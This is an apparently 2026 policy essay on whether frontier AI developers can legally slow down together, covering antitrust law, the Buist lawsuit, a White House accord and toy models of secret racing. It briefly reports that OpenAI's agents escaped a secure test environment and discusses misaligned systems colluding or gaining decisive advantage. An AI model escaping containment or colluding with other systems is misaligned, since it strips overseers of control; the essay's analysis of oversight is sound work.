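President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On 29 September, however, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

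Reuters reported in early December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so an auditor can start work before anyone has settled the standards to audit against.

The accord sets no limit on speed. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is a little harsh, since outside auditors would be better than companies checking only themselves. But confirming that a company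 follows its own procedures does not show that those procedures are adequate, or that the company is going slowly enough.

In November, Amodei outlined a possible law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits that rule out full recursive self-improvement, and would pace frontier development more generally. Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework, including starting to work with embedded evaluators. Amodei hoped to formalise the framework, but still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

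He also described a tension in Anthropic's strategy. A leading company can do more to get other companies to copy its safety practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

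| Date in 2026 | Who | Commitment | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Senior employees of several developers | None by the companies | Asked government to support one |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Ongoing access for embedded evaluators | Proposed, not adopted |
| 12 September | OpenAI | To match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators | None set |
| 12 September | Musk and Hassabis | Public support for Amodei's proposals | None set |
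| 29 September | Six companies | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None |
| November | Anthropic | First steps towards its proposed framework | Proposed for legislation |

### The consumers' lawsuit

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, in a federal court in Northern California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so that subscribers get less for their money. They are asking for an injunction and three times their damages.

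The plaintiffs argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs treat this as evidence that he knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that OpenAI went ahead anyway. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

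The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement looks thin. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), they need facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Four executives can all favour slowing down without agreeing on how much to slow down or what happens to a company that doesn't. Lehane's confirmation that the companies had worked together for weeks helps the plaintiffs more, though the companies could have been discussing safety tests rather than speed. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult because Amodei expected progress to "still seem fast".

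The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Eight days after they sued, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. In the plaintiffs' view, OpenAI may pause whenever it likes, as long as it has not agreed with its rivals to do so.

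The press does not appear to have reported any ruling in the case by early December, less than three months after the plaintiffs filed it. Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation because, as Felstead points out, a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, further class actions and suits by state attorneys general, whatever the eventual result.

### Why the law is harder on a pause than on a purchase

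Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law of 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause looks very much like one, because the companies would agree not to develop or sell certain products for a time.

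Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the evaluators notify the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. There is little risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, but a great deal if they all sign a contract to pause. An intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

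The terms that make a pause effective also make it easier to attack in court. Inspections, penalties for cheating and a duty to notify rivals all help prove that an agreement exists.

Safety might not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Frontier AI differs in that a catastrophe would mainly hurt people who never bought the product. A court might give that some weight, but a company could not count on it.

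Mergers come under a different law, Section 7 of the Clayton Act (1914), which forbids an acquisition whose effect may be substantially to lessen competition. Mergers are not automatically illegal. The companies in a large deal notify the government in advance, and they can try to show that the market will stay competitive or offer to sell part of the business. After the deal, they are free to slow down, because one company cannot conspire with itself. The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that even a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as a single actor. The law can therefore allow two developers to merge and slow down permanently, but forbid them to agree to slow down for six months while they remain separate.

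A merger of the leading developers could still be difficult. Under American merger guidelines issued in 2023, regulators presume that a merger is illegal if the new company would have more than 30% of the market and an index of concentration would rise by more than 100 points. The index is the sum of every company's squared market share, so a merger raises it by twice the product of the two shares. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had 30% of the market, combining them would raise the index by 2 × 30 × 30, or 1,800 points. A merger with a much smaller developer would be more likely to be allowed but would do less to slow the race.

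#### How this applies to the assist clause

No other developer signed OpenAI's charter promise, and publishing it did not by itself create an agreement between competitors. If OpenAI decided alone to stop competing and told nobody in advance, it would have a strong defence under Section 1. The promise to "start assisting" a rival would be harder to defend, because giving the rival staff, chips or model weights would normally require a contract. If OpenAI also agreed to stop competing as part of that deal, the contract would resemble an agreement to divide a market.

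The Supreme Court considered something similar, on a much smaller scale, in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990). Two companies had sold competing bar exam courses in Georgia. One agreed to leave the state and let the other use its materials and brand name in return for a share of the revenue. The price of the course rose from $150 to over $400, and the Court held that the agreement was illegal on its face.

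That case raises a legal problem for a clause that compensates a developer for standing down. Giving OpenAI's shareholders part of the leader's profits would make them more willing to stop, but it would also look more like the payment in Georgia. A sale of the whole company, or of just its chips and models, would probably be judged mainly under the Clayton Act, which covers purchases of assets as well as companies. OpenAI could then seek approval before it gave anything up. Competition law therefore favours the most complete and least reversible way of keeping the promise. A gradual version, in which OpenAI kept its own models and could withdraw its help, would preserve an independent check on the leader but carry more legal risk.

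### Whether an exemption would protect the largest firms

Congress could remove much of this uncertainty. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption, associated with the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, had not become law when the consumers sued.

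Critics fear that an exemption would help the largest developers stay ahead. If today's leading companies set the limit on how fast AI is developed, they can agree to one that preserves their lead and spares them the cost of defending it. They could also write safety standards that only a very large company can afford to meet. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

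For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, polled unnamed antitrust experts on whether developers who slow down together for safety need special protection. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the government, and one argued that existing law could already handle safety cooperation through a standard-setting organisation.

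Defenders of a narrow exemption can reply that it need not cover prices, customers or ordinary product plans. A limit that applies only above a certain level of capability would also bind the leaders first and let smaller developers catch up, which is close to the opposite of entrenching the leaders. A merger between leaders would do more lasting damage to competition than such a limit.

But this reply creates a safety problem, because the developers catching up may be the least cautious ones. Regulators could reduce the problem by applying the same testing and security rules to every developer that reaches the threshold. The rules would have to be affordable for smaller companies, perhaps with the government paying for some of the evaluators. It would also help if a public body set the threshold, rather than the leading companies.

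Official guidance would be quicker than a law. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and several commenters have asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety. A court might find a business review letter persuasive, but the letter does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so it would not have prevented the *Buist* suit.

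A law requiring every frontier developer to slow down would work better than an exemption, because it could set the same limit for all of them, while an exemption would only allow them to agree on one. Felstead notes that companies obeying a legal requirement are not conspiring, so they would not need an exemption. The plaintiffs in *Buist* also say they do not object to developers asking for regulation. But Felstead thought in June that legislation was unlikely soon, and saw no case for excusing AI companies from competition law in general.

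Neither measure would resolve the legal question abroad. Constantin observed that Amodei could ask the US government for a waiver but had nobody to ask in Europe. Under European Union rules, companies normally judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal, though the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. An American waiver would not stop European regulators or customers from challenging a slowdown that affected them.

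### When two developers can keep to a slower pace

Even a legal agreement fails if the developers have good reason to break it. Fudenberg and Koh study when two firms can keep to a slower pace, given that a single disaster would end both firms' profits. A made-up example, simpler than their models, shows why danger and secrecy matter.

Suppose each firm earns a profit of 1 a year until a disaster happens. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which future profits lose value and *h* the yearly rate of disasters. Each firm is then worth 1/(*r* + *h*). If *r* is 10% and *h* stays at 5% when both go slowly, each firm is worth 1/0.15, or 6.7 years of profit. If both race and *h* rises to 20%, each is worth 3.3 years of profit, so both would prefer that they both go slowly.

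But either firm might do better by racing in secret. Suppose it earns 4 a year instead of 1 until its rival notices, after which both race permanently. While only one is racing, the hazard is halfway between the slow and fast rates. Racing in secret then benefits the firm only if it stays hidden for more than about 14 months, because the extra profit from a shorter period does not make up for starting a race that endangers both firms.

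Suppose AI is a tenth as dangerous, so that the hazard is 0.5% when both firms go slowly and 2% when both race. A firm is then worth 9.5 years of profit in the first case and 8.3 in the second. Because a race reduces a firm's value much less than before, the threat of starting one deters less, and cheating is profitable if it stays hidden for just under five months. Firms that believe the danger is low are therefore more likely to race, even if they would both gain a little from restraint. Extreme danger also weakens restraint. With four times the original hazards, cheating is profitable if it stays hidden for about ten months, because neither firm expects to survive long.

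Hidden progress is a more serious problem when AI does the research. If each month of work achieved ten times as much, secret racing would bring an extra 30 a year instead of 3, and cheating in the original example would become worthwhile after less than six weeks. This supports Amodei's proposal for a specific limit on recursive self-improvement. Without one, a developer might gain a large lead before its rivals realised that the agreement had broken down.

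The example assumes that the rival can still respond after it notices a violation. If the first firm to finish gains permanent control of the market, or its AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, there may be no later race for a violator to fear. An agreement is therefore weakest near the end, when restraint matters most. The threat of resuming the race has to be replaced by a measure that works before any firm finishes, such as inspectors who can stop a training run.

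If embedded evaluators always discovered secret racing within a month, developers would not benefit from cheating in any of these cases, as long as their rivals could still respond. But rivals can respond only if someone tells them, and the duty to notify rivals is one of the features that make a pause hard to defend in court. False alarms are another difficulty. If a developer improved quickly by finding a better training method, without breaking any rule, its rivals could mistake this for cheating. It would be safer to inspect the developer after an alarm before imposing a penalty or resuming the race.

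The evaluators would also need access to every developer that matters. If American companies agreed to slow down and a Chinese company close behind did not, the American companies would use up their lead. Amodei's third step would require governments to solve this problem, and he describes verification as a serious challenge.

### Pacing compared with a merger

Inside a merged company, the chief executive can order both former competitors to slow down, and neither can defect. A pact between separate companies needs continual verification, but it has two safety advantages. The developers can still act as checks on one another, and their systems tend to stay close in strength. A merger that extends the leader's lead weakens those checks and widens the gap between the strongest system and the rest.

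The toy calculation from the beginning can show the difference. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned if developers race and a 6% chance if they slow down. If a developer breaks the agreement and hurries, its system has a 15% chance. The figures are illustrative, and the failures are independent.

| Situation | Risk if one misaligned system is enough | Risk if all must be misaligned |
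|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Three keep to a slower pace | 16.9% | 0.02% |
| Two merge, and both remaining developers slow down | 11.6% | 0.36% |
| Two keep to the slower pace, and the third breaks it | 24.9% | 0.05% |

Slowing down lowers the risk in both columns, while the merger lowers one and raises the other. But if one misaligned system is enough for disaster, a merger that really makes the remaining developers slow down is safer than a pact, because one fewer system could go wrong. Even if the remaining developers kept racing, a merger would lower the risk to 19%. A pact among three developers would match that only if it cut each system's chance of being misaligned to about 6.8%.

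The last row may understate the danger of defection. If the developer that broke the pact got far enough ahead, the others could no longer stop its system, and the risk in the second column would rise from 0.05% to at least 15%. A failed pact can therefore produce a single dominant system built by the least careful developer, which would be worse than a merger under a careful one. This is the best reason not to begin a slowdown until inspections are working.

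Common rules could also give the developers common blind spots. If they all rely on the same evaluators, a fault the evaluators don't know how to detect could go unnoticed at every company. Using several teams with different methods and rotating them between developers would help. Evaluators who worked with several developers could also run one developer's model against another's to look for collusion, which no company can easily do alone. Such testing does not restrict any developer's output, so it should carry much less legal risk than a joint pause.

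If developers agree to slow down without merging, their systems could still collude or fight, and the agreement would do less than a merger to reduce the number of organisations whose systems might do so. It would give people more time to study these interactions before the systems become very powerful. The extra time would also help legislators and courts respond to the gradual loss of human influence, but businesses could keep replacing people with the models they already have.

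Those businesses face the same legal obstacle as the developers. In Critch's story, the boards of the automated companies would all prefer to slow down but cannot arrange it. If real competitors agreed to keep people in charge of decisions that software could make faster, their customers could sue them for restraining trade. Without an agreement, each company could keep people in charge on its own and risk losing business, or ask the government to require it of everyone.
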